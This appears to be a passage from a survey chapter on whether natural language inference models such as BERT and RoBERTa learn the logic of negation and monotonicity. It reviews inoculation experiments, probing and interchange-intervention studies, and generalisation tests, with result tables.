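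After training with HELP, BERT got about 122 fewer upward pairs right, and about 109 of those had two downward operators. It now got more than 70% of such pairs wrong, while its accuracy on the other upward pairs hardly changed, from about 84% to 83%. It seems that BERT had learned to prefer more specific hypotheses whenever it saw a downward operator, but had not learned to multiply the signs, which would have given the right answer when there were two.

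The results for "or" suggest that length still influenced BERT. Most valid downward inferences make the sentence longer, but those that drop an alternative from an "or" phrase make it shorter. A model that learned to accept longer hypotheses after words like "not" would improve on downward pairs in general but get worse on those with "or", as BERT did. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because such a model should also have done well on downward pairs with "and", where BERT scored only 40.6%.

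A model that had learned the rule should not lose correct answers on either kind of pair, since the rule covers both. The tiny gain on conditionals is further evidence that the model did not learn it, because the program that built HELP was written to select sentences with "if", "when" and "unless".

Yanaka and colleagues examined 68 problems from the GLUE diagnostic set and FraCaS that all their models still got wrong. In 44 of them, the hypothesis used only words from the premise but did not follow from it, as with the premise "He is either in London or in Paris" and the hypothesis "He is in London". In another 13, the hypothesis did follow but contained words that were not in the premise. HELP contains about 21,000 problems of these two types, so the team doubted that a lack of examples caused the errors.

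### Changing the ratio of upward to downward examples

Yanaka and colleagues also trained BERT on smaller samples of 50 to 5,000 pairs from HELP, with each sample either all upward or all downward. Training on more upward pairs made BERT better at upward inferences and worse at downward ones, and training on more downward pairs did the opposite. This is weak evidence against rule learning, because a model can't learn from upward examples alone that "no" reverses an inference, since they all fit the simple rule "accept the more general hypothesis".

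A better test varied the ratio of upward to downward pairs while keeping the training set at 5,000 pairs. When more than half of the pairs were downward, BERT's downward score overtook its upward score. As the share of downward pairs grew further, BERT became much worse on upward inferences.

Let *p* be the share of downward pairs in the training set. A model that ignores context labels a share 1 − *p* of the pairs correctly if it accepts only more general hypotheses, and a share *p* if it accepts only more specific ones. The second strategy becomes more accurate when *p* passes one half, which is where BERT's scores crossed.

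The full rule is right for every pair at any value of *p*. A set with 70% downward pairs still includes 1,500 upward ones, so a model that can learn the rule has plenty of evidence for both directions. It might still do slightly worse on the rarer direction, and its scores could then also cross at one half, so the crossing point alone is not decisive. The large decline in the minority direction suggests that BERT was following the majority.

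MultiNLI may have limited this effect in the main experiment. Yanaka and colleagues suggest that the dataset acts as a "buffer" because it is large and has very few downward inferences.

The side effects were larger when a model was trained on HELP only after its training on MultiNLI had ended. In 2021, Rozanova and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large this way on part of HELP. Its score on MED's downward pairs rose from 25.8% to 86.3%, but its score on upward pairs fell from 82.1% to 64.5%. It also lost 11 points on the matched genres of MultiNLI and 19 on SNLI.

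They then added a step before the NLI training on HELP, in which they trained RoBERTa to classify contexts with a gap in them, such as "There were no *x* today", as upward or downward. It did this almost perfectly, even for contexts it had not seen. Yet it then scored 65.2% on upward pairs in MED and 85.1% on downward ones, nearly the same as without this step. Either RoBERTa didn't use what it had learned when it judged inferences, or it had only learned to spot words like "no".

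### A more favourable result

*Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that more data can repair these failures. A semantic fragment is a small part of a language whose sentences can be translated into formal logic. The researchers generated eight fragments, six of which covered negation, "and", quantifiers, counting, conditionals and comparatives. For example, "Dave has only visited Israel" contradicts "Dave didn't visit Israel" and entails "Dave didn't visit Russia". Each of the six had 3,000 training pairs, and the test pairs used different names and places.

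The other two fragments covered monotonicity. The simpler one had five quantifiers and at most one relative clause per example, and the harder one had 14 quantifiers and up to three relative clauses. Both used a vocabulary of only 119 words.

Richardson and colleagues changed the inoculation method to protect the benchmark score, and called their version "lossless inoculation". For each number of training examples, from 50 to 3,000, they fine-tuned several copies of the model with different settings, such as the learning rate. They then averaged each copy's accuracy on the fragment and its accuracy on the original benchmark, and kept the copy with the highest average.

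The table shows average accuracy on the two groups of fragments before and after fine-tuning. For ESIM and Decomposable Attention, the "before" scores come from copies trained on SNLI, but the fine-tuned copies were first trained on MultiNLI.

| Model | Logic, before | Logic, after | Monotonicity, before | Monotonicity, after | Change on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.3 | 98.0 | 62.8 | 97.8 | −1.3 |
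| ESIM | 44.3 | 86.4 | 62.8 | 96.5 | −5.9 |
| Decomposable Attention | 42.1 | 71.7 | 48.4 | 93.5 | −6.7 |

BERT learned to handle all the fragments within minutes, with little loss in its benchmark score. After training on the monotonicity fragments alone, it also did well on sentences with entirely different nouns and verbs, so it had not just memorised the vocabulary.

However, Decomposable Attention also reached 93.5% on the monotonicity fragments, even though it ignores word order and so can't determine which operators apply to a phrase. Most of those pairs must therefore be solvable without sentence structure. The hypotheses alone also contain clues to the label, since a BiLSTM given only the hypotheses scored 56.7%, compared with 34.0% for always giving the most common label. Some of these clues probably come from how the program made contradictions, for instance by replacing "some"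 with "no".

Models trained only on fragments also did worse than chance on ordinary benchmarks, and even on the GLUE diagnostic set, which covers many of the same phenomena in sentences written by experts. These models had not been trained on ordinary NLI data, so we can't infer from these results how BERT would have done after both kinds of training.

Rozanova and colleagues provide a better test of transfer, because they fine-tuned a model on the fragments and tested it on MED. After training on the simpler monotonicity fragment, the large RoBERTa's score rose from 25.8% to 65.7% on downward pairs and fell from 82.1% to 74.5% on upward ones, so some of what it learned from the artificial sentences carried over to MED. But when they trained it on the harder fragment too, it scored 35.4% on upward pairs and 61.8% on downward ones. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 34.5%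 and 63.4%, so after the extra training it was apparently giving one answer to almost everything. This may just have been due to a bad choice of training settings, since Richardson and colleagues found that all their models were sensitive to them.

### Attempts since 2025 to repair negation

More recent work has focused on negation. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) gave BERT and RoBERTa extra training on pairs of neighbouring Wikipedia sentences, rather than on examples that resembled the test, before fine-tuning them on NLI. In one task, the model had to tell the real second sentence from a version with its negation added or removed. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" goes with "It didn't display any images" but not with "It displayed some images".

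They then tested the models on NLI pairs that other researchers had altered by negating the main verbs and had relabelled by hand. After extra training on the task just described, the large version of BERT improved from 53.4% to 78.9% on pairs from RTE, a collection from the early textual entailment challenges. It improved only from 50.0% to 52.7% on pairs from SNLI, and from 67.5% to 67.7% on pairs from MultiNLI. The large RoBERTa gained 2.5 points on RTE and almost nothing on the other two. It still scored only 56.5% on the negated SNLI pairs, compared with 93.0% on ordinary ones. The gain on RTE is hard to explain as learning the test's own pattern, since the extra training contained no NLI pairs, but the method did not solve the problem.

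Search systems can also have trouble with negation. They often rely on text encoders, which represent sentences as lists of numbers and may give "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" very similar lists. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite about 31,000 sentences with several kinds of negation and with expressions of uncertainty such as "reportedly". They trained an encoder to give each sentence a list similar to that of its uncertain version and different from those of its negated versions. On a test of ranking documents for queries that differ in negation, the encoder's score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. Its average on 56 general tasks fell slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1.

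With more of this training data, the encoder got better at negation and worse at general tasks. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) reports the same trade-off in search models, where generated data helped with negation but harmed results on MSMarco, a general search benchmark. It also suggests that a lack of suitable training data may not be the only reason these models have difficulty with negation.

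Even a very large number of examples may not be enough. In 2023, García-Ferrero and colleagues built a negation benchmark of about 400,000 sentences. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), fine-tuning improved large language models' results on it but did not fully resolve their problems with negation.

### What a high score after training can mean

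Inoculation is most informative when it fails. If a model still does badly after training on examples of a test, missing data is a less likely explanation, although more examples or different training settings might still have worked. Success is harder to interpret because the examples also contain any patterns the test's makers introduced by accident, as in the number test, and the model may have learned those instead of the rule. Richardson and colleagues call it an open question how far models trained on narrow fragments can generalise beyond them.

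To show whether a model has learned the rule or the accidental pattern, a test needs pairs on which the two give different answers, such as the pairs with two reversals used to test BERT. A larger test without such pairs would not be enough, because both would still give high scores. Keeping these pairs out of the training data also helps. McCoy and colleagues held out some of the HANS templates and found that BERT improved much less on those.

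*Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, a 2026 paper on training models to understand negation, uses two NLI tests that come with their own training examples. It fine-tunes its models on SNLI instead, because training on the tests' own examples gives nearly perfect scores and leaves little room to compare methods.

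## After training on negation, does a model learn the rule itself?

A model that has learned how "not" affects an inference should apply the rule to nouns it has never seen negated, and it should use the rule in reaching its answer. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested BERT for both in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They checked its answers on new nouns, then looked inside the network for the steps of the rule.

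### One noun, with and without "not"

Their dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), has 2,678 pairs. The team took sentences from SNLI's training set and, by hand, replaced one noun in each with a hypernym or hyponym that also occurred in that set. They dropped any pair that sounded unnatural. "Not" applies to the replaced noun in 1,202 pairs, and no downward operator applies to it in the other 1,476.

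One SNLI sentence is "The three children are not holding plants." Replacing "plants" with "flowers" gives "The three children are not holding flowers." With the "plants" sentence as the premise and the "flowers" sentence as the hypothesis, the label is entailment, because children who hold no plants hold no flowers. In the reverse order, the label is neutral, because the children might be holding ferns. Removing "not" from both sentences swaps the labels, because children holding flowers are holding plants, but children holding plants may not be holding flowers.

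Every pair appears in both orders, so a model that always gives the same answer or relies on word overlap scores 50%. The table gives the 2020 accuracy of four models trained on SNLI, before and after fine-tuning on some of the negated pairs.

| Model | SNLI, before | Without "not", before | With "not", before | SNLI, after | With "not", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW | 78.9 | 64.6 | 22.9 | 65.9 | 95.5 |
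| BiLSTM | 81.6 | 73.2 | 37.9 | 74.6 | 93.5 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 96.2 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |

Before fine-tuning, BERT got only about 26 of the 1,202 negated pairs right. Sentence length made the MED results harder to interpret, but here it gives no clue to the answer. BERT's errors are almost exactly those of a model that can identify the more general noun but treats every context as upward-entailing.

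Only 38 SNLI training pairs have negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000 such pairs, but adding it to the training data hardly changed the results. Geiger and colleagues suggest that even these pairs may not involve the right kind of inference. This is consistent with Yanaka and colleagues' finding that MultiNLI contains very few downward inferences.

### A hard but fair test

For fine-tuning, the team split the negated pairs so that no replaced noun appeared in both training and testing. The 1,002 training pairs involve words such as "person", "instrument" and "food", and the 200 held-out pairs involve words such as "dog" and "building". Memorising how "not" affects particular nouns in training would therefore not help a model on the held-out pairs. The team used Richardson and colleagues' lossless inoculation, which protects the benchmark score. BERT's score under negation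 rose from 2.2% to 90.0%, and it lost only 0.3 points on SNLI.

The team calls this task hard but fair. The idea of fairness comes from Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. To rule out missing data as the cause of a failure, they imagined a very simple learner that is told the steps of a calculation and memorises the result of every step it sees. A training set is fair if this learner would then get every test item right, which is guaranteed if training shows each step with every input it can receive.

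They illustrate this with formulas built from true (T), false (F), "not" and "if … then" (⇒). The formula *A* ⇒ *B* is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false.

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| T ⇒ F | T ⇒ not T |
| T ⇒ not F | T ⇒ T |
| F ⇒ not T | F ⇒ not F |
| F ⇒ T | F ⇒ F |

None of the four test formulas occurs in training, but all their answers follow from the training formulas. For "T ⇒ not T", the third training formula shows that "not T" is F, and the first shows that T ⇒ F is false. Without the first formula, the training data would not determine the answer, so the test would be unfair.

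Solving a MoNLI example takes two steps: finding the relation between the nouns and reversing it if "not" is present. BERT's 94.4% accuracy on pairs without "not" suggests that it could already identify most of the relations. The fine-tuning data then included "not" with both kinds of replacement, general to specific and specific to general, so only the combination of "not" with nouns like "dog" was new.

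A fair test can still be very hard. In 2019, Geiger and colleagues generated sentences with two quantifiers, optional negation and optional modifiers. They trained networks on 500,000 pairs, with labels for the phrases as well as the whole sentences. A network that read each sentence word by word got 98.4% of the training pairs right but only 52.5% of the test pairs, where guessing would score 33%. The better of two networks built to follow the steps of the calculation scored 90.3%. The team concluded that the standard designs were at fault. But *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a fine-tuned BERT reached about 90% on this kind of data without a purpose-built structure.

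Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, argue that this definition of fairness is too strict, because it describes one kind of training set that is sufficient for learning the task when other kinds might be sufficient too. They point out that the 2019 paper introduces the condition as sufficient and then calls it a minimal requirement. Their objection matters more for tests of new sentence structures than for MoNLI, where the training data cover both steps.

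### What a pass leaves open

Geiger and colleagues regard BERT's success as only weak evidence that it works out the relation between the nouns. Correct answers alone can't establish that it does, because different internal calculations can produce the same answers.

A version of ESIM trained on the negated pairs alone, without SNLI, scored 98.0%. In all of those pairs, the more specific hypothesis is the entailed one, so ESIM could have learned to accept the more specific hypothesis without using the word "not". The version that was first trained on SNLI lost 31 points on SNLI after fine-tuning, which is consistent with it reversing inferences everywhere. BERT's steady SNLI score suggests that it treated sentences with and without "not" differently. A score on the pairs without "not" after fine-tuning would have tested this directly, but the team's results table doesn't include one.

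The task also covers only a small part of the rule of monotonicity. CBOW scored 95.5% even though it ignores word order, since a model could succeed by detecting "not" or simply assuming it was there. MoNLI has no pairs in which two reversals cancel, which BERT mostly got wrong after training on HELP.

The held-out pairs are not very varied either, since "dog" and "building" account for 152 of the 200. A BERT with no pre-training scored 62.3% on them, which the team took as a sign of some artifacts in the data.

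### Reading BERT's internal states

To look for the rule inside BERT, the team first wrote it as a short algorithm called INFER:

1. Find out whether the hypothesis's noun is more general or more specific than the premise's noun, and store the answer as *lexrel*.
2. If the pair contains "not", reverse *lexrel* and return the result.
3. Otherwise, return *lexrel* unchanged.

A result of "more general" means entailment, and a result of "more specific" means neutral. In the notation used earlier, *lexrel* is *r* and the result is *s* × *r*. If the fine-tuned BERT uses this algorithm, some part of the network must hold *lexrel*, and later parts must use it to produce the label.

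BERT has 12 layers, and each layer represents every word as a vector, or list of numbers. The team examined the vectors for the two nouns and for a special marker at the start of the input, which gave them 36 locations. At each one, they trained a classifier probe, a small model, to predict either *lexrel* or INFER's final answer from the vector. They also trained probes on random labels, because a probe that can learn those may be memorising examples.

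The probes could reliably decode *lexrel* everywhere except in the first two layers of the start marker, and the final answer everywhere except in the marker's first four layers. So in the marker's third and fourth layers, they could decode the relation but not the answer. We would expect this if BERT computes the relation before the answer.

However, a probe can only show that information is present, and the later layers may never use it. The probe may also have learned something simpler than the relation. In a MoNLI pair, a hypothesis with the word "elms" is usually the more specific sentence, so a probe could often predict *lexrel* just by recognising the noun.

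### Swapping one internal state for another

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researchers run the model on two examples, copy a vector from one run into the same place in the other, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation.

Suppose the first example has the premise "The man is not sitting under the trees" and the hypothesis "The man is not sitting under the elms". The second has the premise "The pugs are asleep" and the hypothesis "The dogs are asleep". The label for both is entailment. We replace the third-layer vector for "elms" with the third-layer vector for "dogs".

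If this vector holds *lexrel*, the first example now has the value "more general" instead of "more specific". The word "not" still reverses it, so BERT's answer should change from entailment to neutral. If the vector instead holds the final answer, which was entailment for both examples, or if the later layers don't use the vector, BERT's answer should stay the same. As a further check, a vector from an example that goes from "dogs" to "pugs" should not change the answer, because its relation is the same as that of "trees" and "elms".

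The team tried a random sample of swaps at all 36 locations and chose the most promising location, the hypothesis's noun in the third layer. They then ran about 7 million interventions there, one for every ordered pair of the 2,678 MoNLI examples. BERT did not match INFER across the whole dataset, so the team searched for subsets in which a swap between any two examples always gave the answer that INFER predicts. They found four large subsets, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

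If each swap had a random effect on the answer, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would be less than 10⁻⁸. This rules out pure luck, but it is a weak test because related nouns have similar vectors. The results of different swaps are therefore not independent, which makes large subsets more likely than calculated.

### How far "partially" goes

The four subsets don't overlap and contain 245 examples in total, about 9% of MoNLI. The largest has only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms, so it covers a narrow range of meanings. For these examples, there is good evidence that a single vector plays the same role as *lexrel* in INFER. This evidence is the basis for the paper's claim that BERT "partially" embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation.

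BERT might also use the algorithm on some of the remaining 91% of the examples, but we can't tell from this experiment. Geiger and colleagues note that they tested every pair of examples at only one location, whereas BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, and that *lexrel* might occupy only part of a vector. Their search method also doesn't guarantee finding the largest subset.

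Later work makes the finding look less like a general rule. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that uses training instead of trial and error to find information spread across many units of a network. The method found representations that matched lexical entailment relations perfectly, but these could be broken down into representations of the individual words. Swapping in a vector that holds "pugs" and "dogs" also swaps in their relation, because the relation follows from the two words. The later layers may therefore be using the identities of the words instead of an abstract value like "more general". The paper also studied a simpler relation, whether two things are equal, and found a representation that could not be broken down in this way.

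Researchers also applied interchange interventions to BERT on the sentences with two quantifiers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes the natural hypothesis that BERT does well on them because its layers approximate the tree-like calculation that produced the labels. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, the interventions showed that BERT only partially represents the relations between matching phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread".

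### Do the models represent the direction of a context?

The swaps in MoNLI concern the relation between two nouns, so they don't show where BERT stores the direction of the context, which is the part that models get wrong. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, looked for both the relation and the direction. Their dataset, NLI-XY, combines contexts that have a gap, such as "I did not eat any … for breakfast", with pairs of nouns or phrases, such as "fruit" and "raspberries". No context or pair appears in both the training and the test data.

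The table shows how accurately probes could read each kind of information from the vectors for the two inserted phrases, and how well the models did on the inferences. Guessing would give about 50% for direction. Always choosing one of the most common answers would give about 40% for the word relation and 60% for the inferences.

| Model and training | Direction, by probe | Word relation, by probe | Inferences |
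|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI | 59 | 84 | 59.0 |
| RoBERTa, MultiNLI and HELP | 84 | 76 | 80.7 |
| BART, MultiNLI | 70 | 64 | 60.6 |
| BART, MultiNLI and HELP | 73 | 70 | 79.3 |
| BERT, SNLI | 73 | 51 | 49.1 |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 73 | 51 | 44.8 |

Rozanova and colleagues conclude that models do better on such inferences when the direction of the context is easier to read from their vectors. The results for RoBERTa fit this well. After training on HELP, the probe's accuracy on direction rose by 25 points and RoBERTa's accuracy on the inferences by 22. The results for BART and BERT fit less well. BART, a similar model, gained 19 points on the inferences but only three on the probe. The direction was as readable in BERT as in the retrained BART, yet BERT did worse on the inferences than a model that always answered "non-entailment".

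A later study, *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), tested whether the models use this information. The researchers first erased it. They used a probe to find the directions in the vector space that best separate upward from downward contexts, then removed the vectors' components along those directions until no linear probe could tell the two apart. If a model depends on the information, its accuracy should fall.

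For the RoBERTa trained on HELP, accuracy was 79.8% and changed by less than 0.1 points when the team erased either the direction of the context or the relation between the words. Erasing both together also made little difference. These results don't show that RoBERTa ignored the two features, because accuracy fell by only 1.6 points even when the team erased the entailment label itself. A classifier needs information about the label to predict it correctly, so the erasing must have left some usable information behind. The team concluded that the vectors are highly redundant and that the method removes too little of them.

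The team then did the reverse, keeping only the directions that the probe had found. Accuracy rose quickly towards its normal level as they added the directions for the word relation, but adding those for the direction of the context did not raise it much faster than adding directions at random. There is therefore stronger evidence that these models use word relations than that they use the direction of the context, even after training on HELP. These comparisons are noisy, since as few as three randomly chosen directions sometimes restored full accuracy.

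Changing the sentences instead of the vectors avoids these difficulties. In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023) measured how a model's answers respond when either the context or the word pair changes. A model that follows the rule should change its answer when "did not eat any" becomes "ate some", but give the same answer when "fruit" and "raspberries" become "dogs" and "pugs" in a suitable context.

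### Negation inside large language models

Recent studies have looked for similar mechanisms in models that generate text. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores of a right and a wrong next word. The models scored the right word higher 92% to 97% of the time without negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it. In at least 95% of cases, adding the negation did shift the scores towards the newly correct word, but often too weakly to change which word scored higher.

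Attention heads in the later layers were part of the cause. These components carry information from one word's position to another, and here they promoted words associated with the negated term. When the team stopped these heads from drawing on most of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral-7B and from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. These gains probably overstate the effect somewhat, because the team reported the best result over all possible starting layers for the blocking.

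Zhou and colleagues then asked how Llama arrives at a correct answer. It might suppress words related to the negated term, or it might build a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid". They found signs of both. In the middle layers, the attention output promoted at least one word related to the negated phrase in over 80% of the examples, and suppressed at least one word related to the original term in over 30%. They conclude that the main mechanism is building a representation of the whole phrase. Their criterion was lenient, since one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough.

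Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, give suppression a larger role. They studied questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" in cases where the model gave a suitable answer. In Gemma 3 12B, adding a negation shifted the vector at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, so later layers evidently use this signal. It weakens the heads that retrieve "Madrid" and activates units that promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". Yoon and colleagues conclude that the model does not use its knowledge of the right capital to decide what to exclude. If its original preference for "Madrid" is strong enough, the suppression fails and the model still answers "Madrid".

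The two accounts may differ partly because their questions differ. Almost any city other than Madrid correctly answers the question about Spain, so a model can give a stock alternative. To complete a phrase about a substance that is not a gas, a model has to find something that fits the negated description.

*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) studies GPT-2 Small, a much smaller and older model, because researchers can examine all its layers in detail. Like the two studies of larger models, it covers negation, not monotonicity. A general rule for "not" would need, among other things, a signal that works the same way for many different questions. But a model can use such a signal to avoid saying "Madrid" without being able to infer from "no dogs ran" that no small dogs ran.

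## Can models apply learned patterns in new sentence structures?

Someone who knows how "no" affects an inference can use that knowledge wherever the word occurs, whether at the start of a sentence, after an introductory phrase or inside a relative clause. To test whether a model can do the same, researchers need to know which kinds of sentence it has already seen. Yanaka and colleagues (2020) controlled this by generating all the training and test sentences themselves.

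### Why the team generated its own training data

MultiNLI contains so few downward inferences that a lack of training data could explain almost any failure by a model trained on it. When such a model is right, nobody can tell which training patterns it learned the answer from. Yanaka and colleagues therefore wrote a small grammar that combines eight quantifiers with seven kinds of replacement. "Some", "a few", "at least three" and "more than three" create upward contexts in both arguments, while "no", "few", "at most three" and "less than three" create downward ones. A replacement either swaps a noun for a more general or more specific one, or adds or removes an adjective, a prepositional phrase, a relative clause, an adverb, an "and" phrase or an "or" phrase.

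Half of the pairs are entailments, so guessing scores 50%. The team worked out each label from the rule of monotonicity, then translated the sentences into logic and ran a theorem prover on them. The two methods agreed on every pair, so faulty labels can't explain low scores here.

The team trained three models on these sentences. The LSTM network reads words in order, and the TreeLSTM combines them according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The third model, the smaller version of BERT, was the only one that had already learned from large amounts of running text. The scores below are averages over five runs.

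### Which combinations the models saw

The smallest training set contains one quantifier with every kind of replacement, and one kind of replacement with every quantifier. The test uses the remaining combinations. The paper illustrates the split with "some", "several" and "no".

| Quantifier | Exchanging a noun | Adding or removing an adjective |
|---|---|---|
| some | Training: "Some dogs ran", so "Some animals ran" | Training: "Some small dogs ran", so "Some dogs ran" |
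| several | Training: "Several dogs ran", so "Several animals ran" | Test: "Several small dogs ran", so "Several dogs ran" |
| no | Training: "No animals ran", so "No dogs ran" | Test: "No dogs ran", so "No small dogs ran" |

The training pairs contain all the information needed to answer the test pairs. The examples with "some" show that small dogs are dogs, and the examples with exchanged nouns show that "no" reverses the inference, so a model only has to combine the two. The smallest training set covers 14 of the 56 combinations and leaves 42 for the test.

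BERT scored about 75% on the unseen combinations, while the LSTM and TreeLSTM did no better than guessing. The team then added one more upward and one more downward quantifier, each with all seven replacements. BERT's accuracy rose to 100%, although 30 combinations were still missing from its training data. The other two models improved as the team added more quantifiers, but never reached 100%.

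After BERT had seen a few quantifiers with every replacement, it could work out how the others would behave. A model that had only memorised particular combinations could not have done this.

### A new opening

This success depended on the form of the sentence. In one variation of the test, the team put an adverb in front of both sentences, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran" and "Slowly, several dogs ran". Another began with a phrase such as "Near the shore", and a third moved the replacement from the subject to the object, as in "Some tiger touched several small dogs". The inferences remained valid, and the models already knew the words.

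Accuracy fell significantly for all three models, and fell further as the sentences differed more from those in training. *Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (2022) used the same data, with 3,270 training pairs and about 9,112 test pairs. It confirms that BERT did well on the training pairs but had limited success on the new combinations, and also reports a drop when the sentences had extra adverbs or prepositional phrases.

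Yanaka and colleagues suggest that the models judged each pair mainly by how its sentences began. The quantifier always came first in the simple training sentences, so checking the first word worked as well as finding the quantifier that applied to the phrase, and training didn't favour the more general rule. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

More training data could presumably fix the problem with opening adverbs. But as the team points out, the models would have to see all the combinations again in the new form, which someone who knew the rule would not need.

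### Quantifiers inside clauses

A harder test put a second quantifier inside a relative clause. For example, "Several animals that chased several dogs ran" entails "Several animals that chased several animals ran". The training data contained all the simple sentences. It also contained sentences with one relative clause, but only those whose quantifiers came from a chosen pair, one upward and one downward. The test sentences had the same structure but used other quantifiers.

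The team added these pairs one at a time until the training data included relative clauses with three of the four pairs. No model improved. BERT scored slightly above 50%, and the other two models scored at or below 50%.

In simple sentences, BERT could handle all eight quantifiers after seeing only three of them with every replacement. In relative clauses, seeing six quantifiers was not enough for it to handle the other two, even though it had seen those two in simple sentences. BERT seems to have learned only what "few" does at the start of a short sentence, rather than its general effect.

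### Greater depth

The third experiment tested productivity. Depth 1 means a simple sentence with one quantifier, and each further level adds a clause with another quantifier. At depth 2, "Few lions that hurt at most three small dogs walked" entails the same sentence without "small", because the reversals from "few" and "at most three" cancel.

This time the training data included all eight quantifiers at each depth. The table gives the models' accuracy in 2020 at each depth.

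| Model | Depths in training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 and 2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 49.9 |
| LSTM | 1 and 2 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 75.4 | 57.7 | 45.8 |
| TreeLSTM | 1 and 2 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 86.4 | 58.6 | 48.4 |
| BERT | 1 to 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.9 | 53.5 |
| LSTM | 1 to 3 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 85.2 | 59.7 | 55.1 |
| TreeLSTM | 1 to 3 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 68.0 | 49.6 |

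All the models did better than chance one level beyond their training data, but were close to chance two levels beyond it. Adding depth 3 to BERT's training data only moved this limit one level deeper. Before the addition, BERT scored 75.2% one level beyond its training data and 55.0% two levels beyond. Afterwards, it scored 77.9% and 53.5%. If BERT had been getting closer to the general rule, the extra level should have improved its scores on all the deeper sentences.

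A model that overlooks a single relevant quantifier can fall to 50% accuracy, because half of the quantifiers are downward and the model gets the direction wrong about half the time.

BERT's results one level beyond its training also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. BERT still showed a mild form of the upward bias, although its training data contained equal numbers of upward and downward inferences. At depth 3, it scored 80.5% on upward inferences and 71.2% on downward ones.

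### From complex sentences to simple ones

The fourth test reversed the direction, with the team training the models on sentences of only one depth and testing them on simpler ones. BERT, trained only on depth 3, scored 100% on new pairs at that depth but 49.8% at depth 2 and 49.6% at depth 1. When trained only on depth 4 or 5, it scored about 50% at every lower depth. The other two models did no better.

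A model that multiplies the signs of three quantifiers must determine the sign of each one. It should then also classify "Some dogs ran" as entailing "Some animals ran", which depends on only one sign. So BERT had not learned the general rule at depth 3.

It is less clear whether BERT was unable to learn to treat the parts of a sentence separately. Every training sentence had the same number of quantifiers, so nothing in the data favoured a general rule over one that only worked for that number. BERT handled depths 1 to 3 perfectly when its training included all three, so short sentences were not especially hard for it. Its scores at the untrained depths also varied very little between runs, which is what we would see if it gave the same answer to every pair, perhaps because the short sentences were so unlike anything in its training.

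BERT had probably found some way to combine the signs that worked only at depth 5, rather than just memorising sequences of quantifiers. There are 32,768 possible sequences at that depth, so 300,000 training pairs provide only about nine examples of each, and those nine would have to cover different kinds of replacement. Yet BERT scored 100% on new pairs at depth 5. A better test of whether models can handle the parts separately would be to train them on many levels of complexity and leave out the simplest.

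### Adding MultiNLI

The team also trained models on a mixture of MultiNLI and the generated sentences. The table compares BERT's results after training on the mixture with its results after training on each dataset alone. The MultiNLI scores are for the mismatched genres.

| BERT's training data | MultiNLI | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.6 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 46.8 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
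| Generated, depths 1 and 2 | – | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 49.9 |
| MultiNLI and generated, depths 1 and 2 | 84.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 67.8 | 46.8 | 41.2 |
| MultiNLI and generated, depths 1 to 3 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.9 | 42.4 |

Trained on MultiNLI alone, BERT scored slightly below chance even on sentences like "Some dogs ran". Adding the generated data raised its accuracy on these to 100% and barely lowered its benchmark score. The LSTM could not combine the two tasks, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 64.7% to 39.7%.

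The benchmark score is again a poor guide to how well BERT applies the rule. BERT scored between 84.0% and 84.6% on MultiNLI in all three cases, while its accuracy at depth 3 was 46.8%, 67.8% or 100%, depending on what else was in the training data.

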